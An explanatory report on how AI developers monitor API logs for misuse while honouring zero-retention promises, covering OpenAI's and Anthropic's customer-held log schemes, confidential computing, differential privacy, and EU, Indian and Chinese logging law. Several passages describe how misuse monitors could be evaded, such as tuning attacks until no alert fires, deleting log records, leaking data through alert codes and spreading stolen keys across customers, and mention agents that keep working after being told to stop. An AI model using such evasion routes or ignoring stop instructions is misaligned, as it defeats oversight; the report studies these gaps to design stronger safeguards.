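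The case is weak evidence for storing more text, because OpenAI already had the text in June 2025 and its reviewers read it. A better way of recognising a banned user might have helped more, and that requires a record of who she was but not a month of everybody's conversations. The case is also a problem for anyone who wants chatbots to work like Signal. If OpenAI had been unable to see the conversations, it couldn't have banned the account and would never have had to decide whether to call the police.

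A media report in November alleged that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories, according to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026). If it did, a refusal might have helped without anyone storing or reporting anything. But investigators can test the allegation only against a record of the chats.

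### Less intrusive safeguards

Real-time blocking, the obvious alternative to keeping logs, can stop harmful answers, but it also blocks legitimate questions. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when an older model answered the questions it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Most customers would see fewer refusals, because such tests contain far more science than ordinary use. Still, Anthropic had accepted this much inconvenience to honest scientists and thought it needed stored logs as well. A stricter filter would block more of these scientists and still couldn't connect two innocent-looking questions from separate conversations.

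Identity checks for all users would address some of what went wrong with Van Rootselaar's second account, because a banned user would need somebody else's documents to return. Few such systems exist. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) describes a "near-total absence of identity infrastructure" around frontier AI. Identity checks also do little about stolen keys, because a thief using the Frankfurt bank's key looks like the bank. A provider that checks passports can also attach a real name to every prompt it keeps, which makes any leak of its logs more dangerous. *OpenMedia to CHPC* (Schuler) describes how the digital-rights group OpenMedia asked Canadian MPs to rethink a related idea, the age checks in Bill C-34.

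With vetted access, the developer checks a customer once and then gives it a model that others can't have. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models, which it offered to about 50 organisations in April and 150 by June, according to Forrester. A developer can feasibly vet 150 organisations but not hundreds of millions of people, and everyone else is left with a weaker model. Anthropic also doesn't treat vetting as a replacement for logs. It excludes the Mythos models from its temporary zero-retention exemption, probably because they have fewer automatic safeguards and a stolen or misused account could do more damage.

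Keeping only metadata works better than critics of zero retention tend to admit, because flag counts are enough to catch repeat offenders. But metadata is not enough for a provider to judge what a flag means. In June 2025, OpenAI could not have told from a violent-content score alone whether a user was a novelist or a future killer. A company that reported people to the police based only on a score would treat them worse than if someone had read the conversation.

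Metadata can also be sensitive. An entry showing that someone at a small law firm set off the poison filter 12 times on the night before a murder trial reveals a lot about the defence. Willing advises companies buying "zero retention" to ask whether the provider keeps metadata and safety signals, and who can see them.

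## Customer-held logs checked by the developer's software

Many of the businesses that disliked Anthropic's June rule didn't mind software searching their prompts but didn't want another company to store them. A developer can accommodate these businesses by leaving the logs in their storage and having its software read them there. OpenAI and Anthropic announced systems that work like this within two weeks of each other in 2026. The day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the companies had arrived at "the same conclusion - and the same solution", according to The Stack. The systems have a lot in common, but they differ in who is told about an alarm, which matters when the customer caused it.

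### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). For a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), it works like this:

1. The model answers a request, and OpenAI's existing automatic checks examine that one exchange.
2. The prompt and answer stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI keeps neither.
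3. OpenAI's software examines related exchanges together. It might notice someone repeatedly probing the safeguards, or an agent that keeps working after the user has told it to stop.
4. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI receives the category of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can look up the conversation in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, show OpenAI the relevant part.

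OpenAI's staff never see the text unless the customer shares it, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse material.

In August OpenAI was also developing a second version, in which it would store the text on its own machines, encrypted with keys the customer controls. By 23 November its terms included a similar arrangement, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI can impose on a customer. OpenAI holds the encrypted logs itself, but it doesn't promise in those terms that the customer will control the keys. Its scheme for customers' own keys covers application records, which are separate from these logs. OpenAI also reserves the right to have people review the logs where the law requires it, and it would need the customer's help to do that if only the customer had the keys. A customer that needs sole control of the keys should get that promise in writing.

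OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper at the same time. Until then, the technical details were not public, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. By 23 November, OpenAI's developer guide listed ZDR with PSP among its retention options and referred customers to a setup guide and the white paper.

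### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, and the system was in public beta by 24 November, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). Customers can opt separately into each of its three parts: storage in their own cloud account, encryption with their own keys, and review by software alone. A company could presumably choose the storage and still let Anthropic's staff check what the software flags.

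Prompts and answers go into the customer's storage at Amazon or Google. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Software then analyses a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Pogorelec's example is an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

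When the software finds a pattern, it creates an alert without any prompts or answers in it. The customer's security team can collect the alert from storage or feed it into the system it uses for other security warnings. (Anthropic calls this alert a "Safety Case", which is unfortunate, because it has nothing to do with the written arguments that a model is safe.)

Anthropic runs the software for customers who buy from it directly. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs it and the data stays in that company's environment. If the Frankfurt bank used EFS through Bedrock, AWS would do the checking. Microsoft Foundry was not yet supported in late November.

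Some terms are still vague. Anthropic doesn't give the length of the rolling window in its announcement, and customers store the data under their own retention policies, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data*. If a customer could keep only one day of traffic, the software would miss most of what a 30-day log would show, so Anthropic presumably sets a minimum. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the customer's company can ever read the text. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can. But Help Net Security quotes Scott DePasquale, who heads a group representing the security chiefs of large US banks, as saying its members had worked out "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", which suggests that such conditions exist.

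Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and for each time the software reads the data. These charges probably won't deter a bank. Suppose it has 5,000 programmers who each send 200 requests a day, with about 75 kilobytes of text per request. A 30-day log would hold about 2.25 terabytes, which costs around $50 a month to store at a typical list price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte. Reading the log repeatedly would cost more than storing it, and paying people to investigate the alerts would cost far more than either.

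| | PSP with ZDR | Private Retention with PSP | EFS from Anthropic | EFS on Bedrock or Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's infrastructure | OpenAI's infrastructure | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Customer controls the storage | Not specified in the terms | Customer, if it opts in | Customer, if it opts in |
| Who runs the software | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon or Google |
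| Who receives the alarm | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The same, according to the August preview | Customer | Customer |
| Who may read flagged text | Customer | OpenAI only if the law requires it | Customer | Customer |
| Who can suspend access | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, probably | The cloud company, probably |

The last row is partly a guess, because Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores an alert. Under the temporary ZDR terms, Anthropic continues to apply its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, and it would probably keep those powers under EFS.

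### What the customer's keys protect

With customer-managed keys, the storage system normally encrypts each file with a separate data key, then has the customer's key service encrypt that data key with a master key. To open a file, the monitoring software must have the key service decrypt the file's data key. The customer can therefore log every request and cut off the software's access at any time by refusing further requests. Someone who stole the stored files could not read them.

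But the software can only check the text after decrypting it. Once it has the data key, it could save a copy or show the text to an employee, and the key service's records would look the same as for an ordinary check. The provider's machines also had the prompt in readable form when the model answered it. So the keys protect only the stored copy, and for everything else the customer has to trust the provider.

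Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks OpenAI's design is perfectly feasible but hard to verify, according to *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site CBINEWS. That seems right. Security companies have analysed derived signals for decades, but a bank's regulator will want more than an assurance that nobody looked at the data.

### Enforcing the promise with hardware

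Confidential computing could provide some of that verification. The developer would run its monitoring software inside protected hardware, and the customer's key service would release keys only to that software:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. A processor loads the program into memory that it encrypts, so that the machine's operator can't read it.
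3. The processor computes the hash of what it loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is the remote attestation.
4. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. If both are right, it releases the data key to the program.
5. The program decrypts the text, analyses it and sends out only the alert.

If an employee added a line of code that saved prompts to disk, the hash would change and the key service would not release the key.

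Meta uses attestation in a similar way for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summarising messages. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. Before sending anything, the phone checks the attestation against a ledger kept by a third party. An operator could build a special version of the program to spy on one person and give her phone a genuine hash of it, but would have to register that version in the ledger, where an outsider could find it.

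When they announced their systems, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned protected hardware, but OpenAI is working on it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a privacy infrastructure team there, argues in the abstract of his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can give "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone. He also lists problems that come with these designs, including software updates, incidents and appeals.

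Updates are a problem because the developer has to change its detectors whenever attackers find a way round them, and each change produces a new hash. If the customer must approve every change, a fix for a new jailbreak might be delayed while a committee at the bank reviews it. If the customer instead accepts any program the developer has signed, the attestation proves only that the developer approved the program, so the customer again has to trust the developer.

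The customer also can't learn what the program does from its hash. Somebody has to read the code, and the developer won't want to publish a detector that attackers could study. An independent auditor could read the code in confidence and vouch for the program with that hash, but the customer would have to trust the auditor.

The auditor would also have to check the alerts, because even a very small signal can carry text. An alert with eight possible categories and four levels of severity has 32 combinations, which can carry five bits of information. A random 20-character password contains about 131 bits, so a program written to leak data could send one in 27 false alerts. Nobody has suggested that either company would do this, but "no content leaves" is true only if the number of alerts is small or the program was not written to leak data.

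The hardware has weaknesses too. In 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which taps a server's memory connection with less than $1,000 of equipment and can extract the keys used for attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out remote attackers but not the data centre's operator, whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out.

Protecting only the monitoring program does not protect the servers that run the model. If staff could read prompts on those servers, preventing them from reading the same prompts later in the customer's storage would make little difference.

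### Summaries instead of conversations

A developer sometimes needs only totals, for example to find out whether a new kind of fraud is spreading. Anthropic described an early system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A Claude model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic. Clio groups conversations with similar notes, and Claude writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups below a minimum size, and staff normally see only the descriptions of the remaining groups.

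Anthropic also used Clio to look for abuse and found a coordinated network of accounts using similarly structured prompts to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio's privacy protection depends on Claude leaving out private details and on Anthropic following its own procedures.

Google later built a system with firmer guarantees. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes how a language model running in attested hardware sorts and summarises what people do, and the system then adds random noise to the number of people in each category. Google uses the system for Recorder, a transcription app on its Pixel phones. Google Research acknowledges that the guarantee is subject to "known weaknesses" in current hardware.

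The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the published results. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's data is missing from D′. A system M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely because one person's data was included.

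Summaries with noise added for privacy can show how people commonly use a model, but they are bad for catching a lone attacker. Suppose the system counts how many people asked about making nerve agents and adds standard (Laplace) noise for ε = 1. The published count will be 1 or more half the time if one person asked, and 18% of the time if nobody did. Someone who sees a count of 1 therefore learns very little, as the noise is meant to ensure. If 10,000 people asked, the noise would make no practical difference. A developer could use such summaries to decide what its detectors should look for, but it would still need alerts about particular accounts to stop anyone.

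### An honest customer with a stolen key

Customer-held logs work best when the customer is honest and a thief is using its key. Suppose the Frankfurt bank has set up EFS through Bedrock before the thief starts using Fable. The bank's settings still have no effect on his copy of Claude Code, but his requests pass through the bank's account, so their full text goes to the bank's storage. AWS's software may detect signs of a stolen credential and create an alert. The bank's security team can then read the text and check whether anyone had ordered a test, whereas AWS would have had to ask the bank.

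Somebody still has to read the alert in time. One intruder mentioned earlier took over a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. If that happened on a Saturday night at a bank with no night or weekend staff, nobody would read the alert until Monday morning.

That intruder may also be able to reach a log the customer keeps, because a thief who controls the bank's cloud environment may control the storage where the log is. He could delete the evidence, or read a month of the bank's prompts, which might include more passwords. If AWS or Anthropic held the log, he would have to break into that company too. The bank can reduce the risk by keeping the log in a separate account, with storage settings that prevent anyone from deleting files for a fixed time.

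### A malicious customer

The same arrangement works much less well if the customer is the attacker. Suppose the owner of a small security firm uses the model to break into companies that never hired him. Under EFS, the alerts go to his firm. Anthropic says that customers' "people take it from there", so he would be the one handling alerts about his own attacks.

He could even use the alerts to test attacks, adjusting his method until no alert arrived. Under PSP he would receive the full alert, while OpenAI would see only its category and severity.

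OpenAI receives alerts, so if it gets several severe ones for cyberattacks, it can ask the firm for an explanation or suspend the account. The firm will say that a client had authorised the work, and OpenAI can't check this against the conversation unless the firm shares it. OpenAI could ask for the client's contract, or suspend the account until the firm shares some of the conversation. Anthropic could do much the same if it received a copy of each alert, but it doesn't say in its announcement whether it does.

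He could also tamper with the log. If the monitoring software reads only what is in his storage, he might delete the worst conversations first or withdraw the software's access to the keys. The provider can guard against this without keeping any text, because every request passes through its machines. It could compute a hash for each record that also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ).

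The provider would keep only the latest hash, which is typically 32 bytes long. When the software reads the log, it recomputes the chain. If the customer has removed or changed any record, the final value won't match the hash the provider kept. The provider couldn't recover the missing text, but it could refuse further requests until the customer explained the gap. OpenAI's "additional technical and operational requirements" for ZDR with PSP might include something like this.

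The main protection at present may be that neither company offers the arrangement to everyone. OpenAI approves customers for ZDR, and Anthropic decides who is eligible for EFS. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals, though one of its employees might be a criminal. In that case, the alert would go to the bank's security team, which helps only if the employee isn't on that team.

### An attack spread across several customers

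Suppose a thief steals keys from 20 customers and sends ten requests with each. In the earlier example, a provider had only about a 5% chance of catching an attacker who split his requests this way. Storing the logs with the customers doesn't improve those odds if the software examines each customer's logs separately. Both developers say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether its software compares different customers' logs.

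Even if the developer received every flag, it would need a way to connect the ones the thief produced. At the rates in that example, there would be about six. If each company had 1,000 honest employees who each sent 200 requests, a check that wrongly flags 0.1% of requests would add 4,000 false flags.

Goutam, Kippen and colleagues (2026) designed a system for phone logs that offers a possible approach. It replaces personal details with tokens made by a keyed hash, so the same detail always produces the same token. It then encrypts the tokens with keys that change daily. An investigator with temporary access to the tokens can see which entries share a detail without seeing the detail itself.

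A developer could replace internet addresses with tokens made by hashing them with a secret key. If the same token appeared in flags from six unrelated companies, it would look suspicious, and no company would have revealed an address or a prompt. The key would need careful protection because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. Anyone who had the key and could compute ten million hashes a second could match every token to its address in about seven minutes. The developer could keep the key inside attested hardware. Even then, the thief could defeat the scheme by using a different address for each company.

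Someone also has to make the comparison. OpenAI is well placed to do this for PSP because it receives a signal from every customer, although it won't see activity too faint to trigger an alert. With EFS, Amazon checks Bedrock customers and Google checks its own, so Amazon, Google and Anthropic would have to exchange tokens to catch a thief who used keys from all three.

### A false alarm

Legitimate work can also trigger alerts. If the Frankfurt bank's own testers probe its network, the software may well report an attack. The bank's security team can read the text, recognise a test it ordered and close the alert without anyone outside the bank seeing the text. Under Anthropic's default rule, someone outside the bank might have read the testers' notes about its weak points.

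If 5,000 honest programmers each send 200 requests a day, the three-flag rule described earlier would produce about six false alarms a day, even if the software resets its count every morning. A big bank could cope with that many. A small law firm would get far fewer but might have nobody who knew what to do with them.

A provider can't suspend the bank six times a day, so it has to tolerate alarms from customers it trusts. But the bank and the criminal security firm would both say that the work was an authorised test. The provider would let the criminal firm continue if it accepted that explanation from everyone, but demanding proof would force honest customers to hand over the text they adopted the system to protect. If OpenAI suspended a defence lawyer's account over questions about poison, she might have to choose between showing OpenAI her client's secrets and doing without the model.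 She could perhaps describe the case in general terms, but OpenAI would have to decide whether to believe her.

### What developers lose when their staff can't read the text

Even when the customer holds the logs, the developer can search for attacks that no earlier check flagged, as long as its software can still read a month of stored text. That search was the main reason for storing everything.

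The developer loses the ability to judge the results. Anthropic's search of its contractors' chats, for example, ended with employees reading the suspicious transcripts. With customer-held logs, each customer's staff would have to read any suspicious transcripts themselves. They know their own work but probably wouldn't recognize a dangerous question about a pathogen, and they might prefer not to find anything.

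The developer also can't learn from its mistakes as easily. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't use EFS data to train models or classifiers. If an attacker invents a jailbreak on an EFS customer's account, the software might catch it, but Anthropic's engineers wouldn't see how it worked until the customer shared it or someone used it elsewhere, perhaps on a consumer account, where Anthropic keeps the text.

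Anthropic accepts that a person adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, but replies that customers' own teams are already trained and cleared to see the material. OpenAI replies that customers can choose to share information when they appeal or help with an investigation. These are good answers for a customer like Wells Fargo, but weaker for a company that has just discovered an embarrassing crime by one of its employees, because it has good reasons not to tell its AI supplier. CBINEWS reports that Gogia thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

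Developers could still measure how well the software works without reading anyone's text. If a customer consents, a tester could run fake attacks through the customer's account and count how many produce an alert. The test would need many attacks to be reassuring. If the software caught all of 20 fake attacks, it could still be missing up to 14% of attacks like them, at 95% confidence. After 300 without a miss, the limit would be about 1%. Real attackers may also do things that no tester thought of, and a developer that can't read the text has fewer chances to discover them.

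## Laws on where logs are kept and for how long

If a customer holds its own logs, the law may determine which country it stores them in and when it deletes them. Four kinds of rule matter, and a company can obey one while breaking another.

Suppose the Frankfurt bank builds a hiring tool on a Claude model. The tool scores job applications, and each run logs the applicant's name, part of her CV and her score.

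- Some laws limit sending the entry abroad. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bank may send it to a server in Virginia only if it has a legal route for the transfer.
- Some laws require the bank to keep data at home. If Chinese regulators classed the bank's Shanghai branch as critical infrastructure, the branch would have to store its applicants' details in mainland China.
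- Some set a minimum time. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the bank to keep the tool's logs for at least six months, in whatever country it likes.
- Some require deletion. The GDPR tells the bank to erase the applicant's details once it no longer needs them for the purpose it collected them for.

### Exports under the GDPR

The GDPR covers personal data, which means information about an identifiable person. It regulates processing as well as storage, so sending a prompt about an applicant to a GPU in Virginia can fall under its rules on transfers even if nobody there keeps a copy, as with zero data retention.

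A company in the European Economic Area has three main ways to send personal data outside the area. The simplest is an adequacy decision, a finding that another country offers an "essentially equivalent" level of protection, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. Without one, the company can use a safeguard such as standard contractual clauses, contract terms approved by the European Commission. It can also rely on exceptions for transfers that are necessary in a particular case, such as booking a hotel abroad.

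Microsoft's flex routing may send a European's Copilot request to Canada, the United States or Australia, so it could need more than one legal basis for transfers. The EU's adequacy decision for Canada covers commercial organisations, while its decision for the United States covers only companies that have signed up. Australia has no adequacy decision, so a transfer there would normally rely on contract clauses.

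None of this makes the GDPR a localisation law. It doesn't require a copy of the logs to be kept in Europe, and a bank with a valid transfer route can keep its only copy in Virginia. Storing a copy in Frankfurt also doesn't make it legal to send another one to Virginia. Within the EU, the GDPR limits localisation, because it forbids member states to block the flow of personal data between them on privacy grounds.

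Companies often treat the GDPR as a localisation law, even though it isn't one, because processing data in Europe avoids much of the effort involved in transferring it abroad. A company that relies on standard contractual clauses for a transfer has to check whether the destination's laws would stop the recipient from honouring them. But an American provider may still face US legal process for data stored in Europe, as Baker Donelson's *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* warns.

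### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission adopted in 2023, is the third EU adequacy decision for the United States. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the first two, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because US surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The current framework had more than 3,700 participants in November, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

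Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's decision. He argued that American agencies collect data in bulk without prior authorisation, and that the Data Protection Review Court, the US body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, isn't independent. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it held that bulk collection needs judicial review afterwards but not authorisation beforehand, and that the Review Court provides that review. Latombe appealed on 31 October, asking the higher court to set the judgment aside and annul the Commission's decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026.

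The framework faced a second threat on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and EU treaties require independent oversight of data protection. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the privacy group noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and argues that the whole structure has collapsed. Max Schrems, noyb's honorary chair, brought the cases that ended the two earlier arrangements. In July the board of European data protection regulators asked the Commission to review the framework.

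Officials on both sides told a conference in November that they saw no danger. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce said the FTC remained able and obliged to enforce companies' commitments. That may be true, but it doesn't address noyb's objection that the president now controls the FTC, since an agency can work well under his control. Still, the framework stays valid until the Commission withdraws it or the court annuls it, so noyb's headline was premature.

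If the framework ended, the bank could switch to standard clauses, but how much that would help depends on why it ended. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the *Slaughter* ruling did not affect the other transfer tools. Switching would do less to address Latombe's complaint about surveillance, because a bank using standard clauses must also consider what American agencies can do with the data.

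### Monitoring for misuse

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation also limits a provider to processing only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The provider may not keep that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires, but the GDPR doesn't set a number of days. A regulator examining a 30-day log of all users' prompts would ask whether the provider could catch the same attackers with less data.

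That would reopen the dispute over flags and full text, and Anthropic's offer of customer-held logs has made its side a little harder to defend. If the software works well on a log in Wells Fargo's storage, Anthropic will have trouble arguing that it needs its own copy of a similar bank's prompts. It can more plausibly argue that it needs a copy of a small firm's prompts when the firm has nobody to read the alerts.

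The provider also needs a legal basis, most likely "legitimate interests". This requires it to identify a real interest, show that the processing is necessary for that interest, and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. The GDPR's preamble gives preventing fraud and protecting networks as examples, and stopping a thief from using a stolen key is close to both. The provider's contract with the bank is a poor basis because the applicants and depositors named in the prompts never signed it. Legal obligation also fits poorly, because EU law places no general duty on developers to search prompts for misuse.

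A narrow duty to deal with misuse began to apply on 2 December 2026. Under amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not sell an AI system that foreseeably produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented, unless the system has adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must also correct misuse that the company observes or others report. The preamble lists "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible measures. An image generator's provider could therefore cite this law to justify some monitoring, although the law doesn't require it to keep prompts.

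The case for broad monitoring is weakest for sensitive data. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters, and companies can't process it on the basis of a legitimate interest alone. Any provider that keeps a month of consumer conversations will hold a great deal of it. The 2026 amendments allow companies to use such data to find and correct bias in AI systems, under conditions that include deleting it afterwards, but contain no similar permission for catching misuse.

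### Whose instructions the provider follows

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's documented instructions. When the bank sends an application to a model and gets back a score, the bank is the controller and the provider is its processor. A processor that starts deciding the purposes becomes a controller for that processing.

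If the provider keeps the application for 30 days to look for misuse, it looks like a controller for the monitoring and a processor for the scoring, whatever the contract calls it. The bank can't stop the monitoring without giving up the model. The provider also monitors partly to protect other people and its own business, and it may use the results against the bank. It could argue that it is still only a processor, because the bank accepted the monitoring in the contract and a secure service is part of what the bank bought. As a controller, the provider would have to have its own legal basis, tell people about the monitoring, and handle their requests for access or deletion.

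Having the customer hold the logs affects whether the provider is a controller or a processor, but doesn't settle it. A provider whose software sends alerts to the bank, as under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is much closer to a processor. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI also gets a signal, so it is probably a controller at least for what it does with that signal.

Anthropic may share responsibility for the Fable prompts that it requires AWS to keep on Bedrock, even though it can't read them. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that a German company running a Facebook page was a joint controller with Facebook, although the company received only anonymous statistics about the page's visitors. No EU court seems to have decided whether this reasoning applies to AI logs.

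### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act requires companies to keep some logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, mark students or identify people by their faces, as well as safety components in certain regulated products. The bank's hiring tool is high-risk, but its coding agent and ordinary chatbots are not, so the requirement doesn't cover most of the logs that providers and customers argued about in 2026.

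The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it operates. The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. It doesn't require logs to contain full prompts and answers.

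In this Act, the provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The provider must keep the automatic logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, possibly for longer than six months. The bank built its hiring tool for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer.

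None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the bank starts using its tool before the first date, the duties will apply only once it significantly changes the tool's design. (Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The amendments don't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. If it does, the exemption won't last long, because developers often retire models.

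A provider outside the EU has the same duties if it puts its system on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act (2026) shows. But the Act doesn't require the logs to be kept in any particular place, so six months of logs in Ohio would satisfy the logging articles. A provider's 30-day misuse log would be too short, and the bank shouldn't rely on one. It needs its own log, which it can keep even if the model's developer retains nothing.

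### Why the Act gives developers no right to customers' logs

A developer can't use these articles to demand its customers' logs. The six-month duty falls on the provider and the deployer of the hiring system, and Anthropic is neither, because it only supplies a component. Even if Anthropic sold a finished hiring tool, Article 19 would cover only the logs under Anthropic's control and wouldn't oblige the bank to hand over others. Article 26 requires a deployer to warn the system's provider about risks and serious incidents, but it doesn't require the deployer to send the logs.

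Article 25 of the Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through a case like the Frankfurt bank's with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They conclude that a company building a hiring tool on another company's model is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements, including record-keeping, but may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer.

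The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, comes closest of any EU text to supporting developers. Developers that sign it commit to monitoring their models after release, and must include their own products in this monitoring. The code gives "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis" as one of eleven example methods, alongside bug bounties and user feedback. It therefore gives OpenAI a reason to watch how people use ChatGPT, but it can't override a bank's contract or the GDPR.

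A regulator has a stronger claim to logs than a developer does. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order a company to retain any data it considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. Such an order could suspend OpenAI's usual deletion of logs, much as the New York court's order did in 2025.

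### India and China

In April 2022 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies to keep logs of all their computer systems for at least 180 days, on a rolling basis, "within the Indian jurisdiction" (CERT-In, 2022). CERT-In can order them to produce the logs, according to the Internet Society (2022), and they must supply logs when they report an incident.

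The law firm Linklaters found that two answers in CERT-In's FAQ conflict on where logs must be kept. One allows a company to store logs abroad if it can produce them for CERT-In in a reasonable time. The next requires foreign service providers to store their logs in India. Linklaters thought it unlikely that CERT-In meant to relax the rule that logs be kept in India.

Nishith Desai Associates, another law firm, points out that the directions also don't specify which kinds of logs a company must keep. For example, an insurer in Mumbai that uses an OpenAI model with zero data retention must still log its own systems, even though OpenAI deletes the prompts. The insurer might reasonably decide that logging times, accounts and errors is enough. A more cautious compliance officer might keep every prompt, and the insurer would then hold six months of customers' medical details that the directions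 don't clearly require it to keep.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017 with amendments effective from January 2026, requires network operators to keep the relevant network logs for at least six months. That provision doesn't specify where. A separate provision requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store in mainland China the personal information and important data they collect there, and to pass a security assessment before exporting any of it. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 extends the storage requirement to companies that handle personal information above a quantity set by the internet regulator.

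A small chain of bakeries in Chengdu with an ordering chatbot would have to keep network logs but could probably send some customer data abroad. Since March 2024, companies outside the critical category have been able to export the non-sensitive personal information of fewer than 100,000 people a year without an assessment, standard contract or certificate. A big Chinese bank would have to keep network logs and would also face limits on sending data abroad.

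China also restricts retention. Its 2023 measures on generative AI forbid providers to unlawfully keep prompts and usage records that could identify a user. The ban covers only unlawful retention, so providers must still keep the logs that other laws require, including those covered by the six-month rule.

| Rule | Who must keep logs | Minimum time | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Six months | Not specified |
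| CERT-In directions | Companies, service providers, data centres and government bodies | 180 days | India, with conflicting guidance |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Six months | Not specified, but some operators must store personal data in China |

The periods differ slightly. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so a company that deletes its logs after exactly 180 days complies in India but falls just short of the other two rules.

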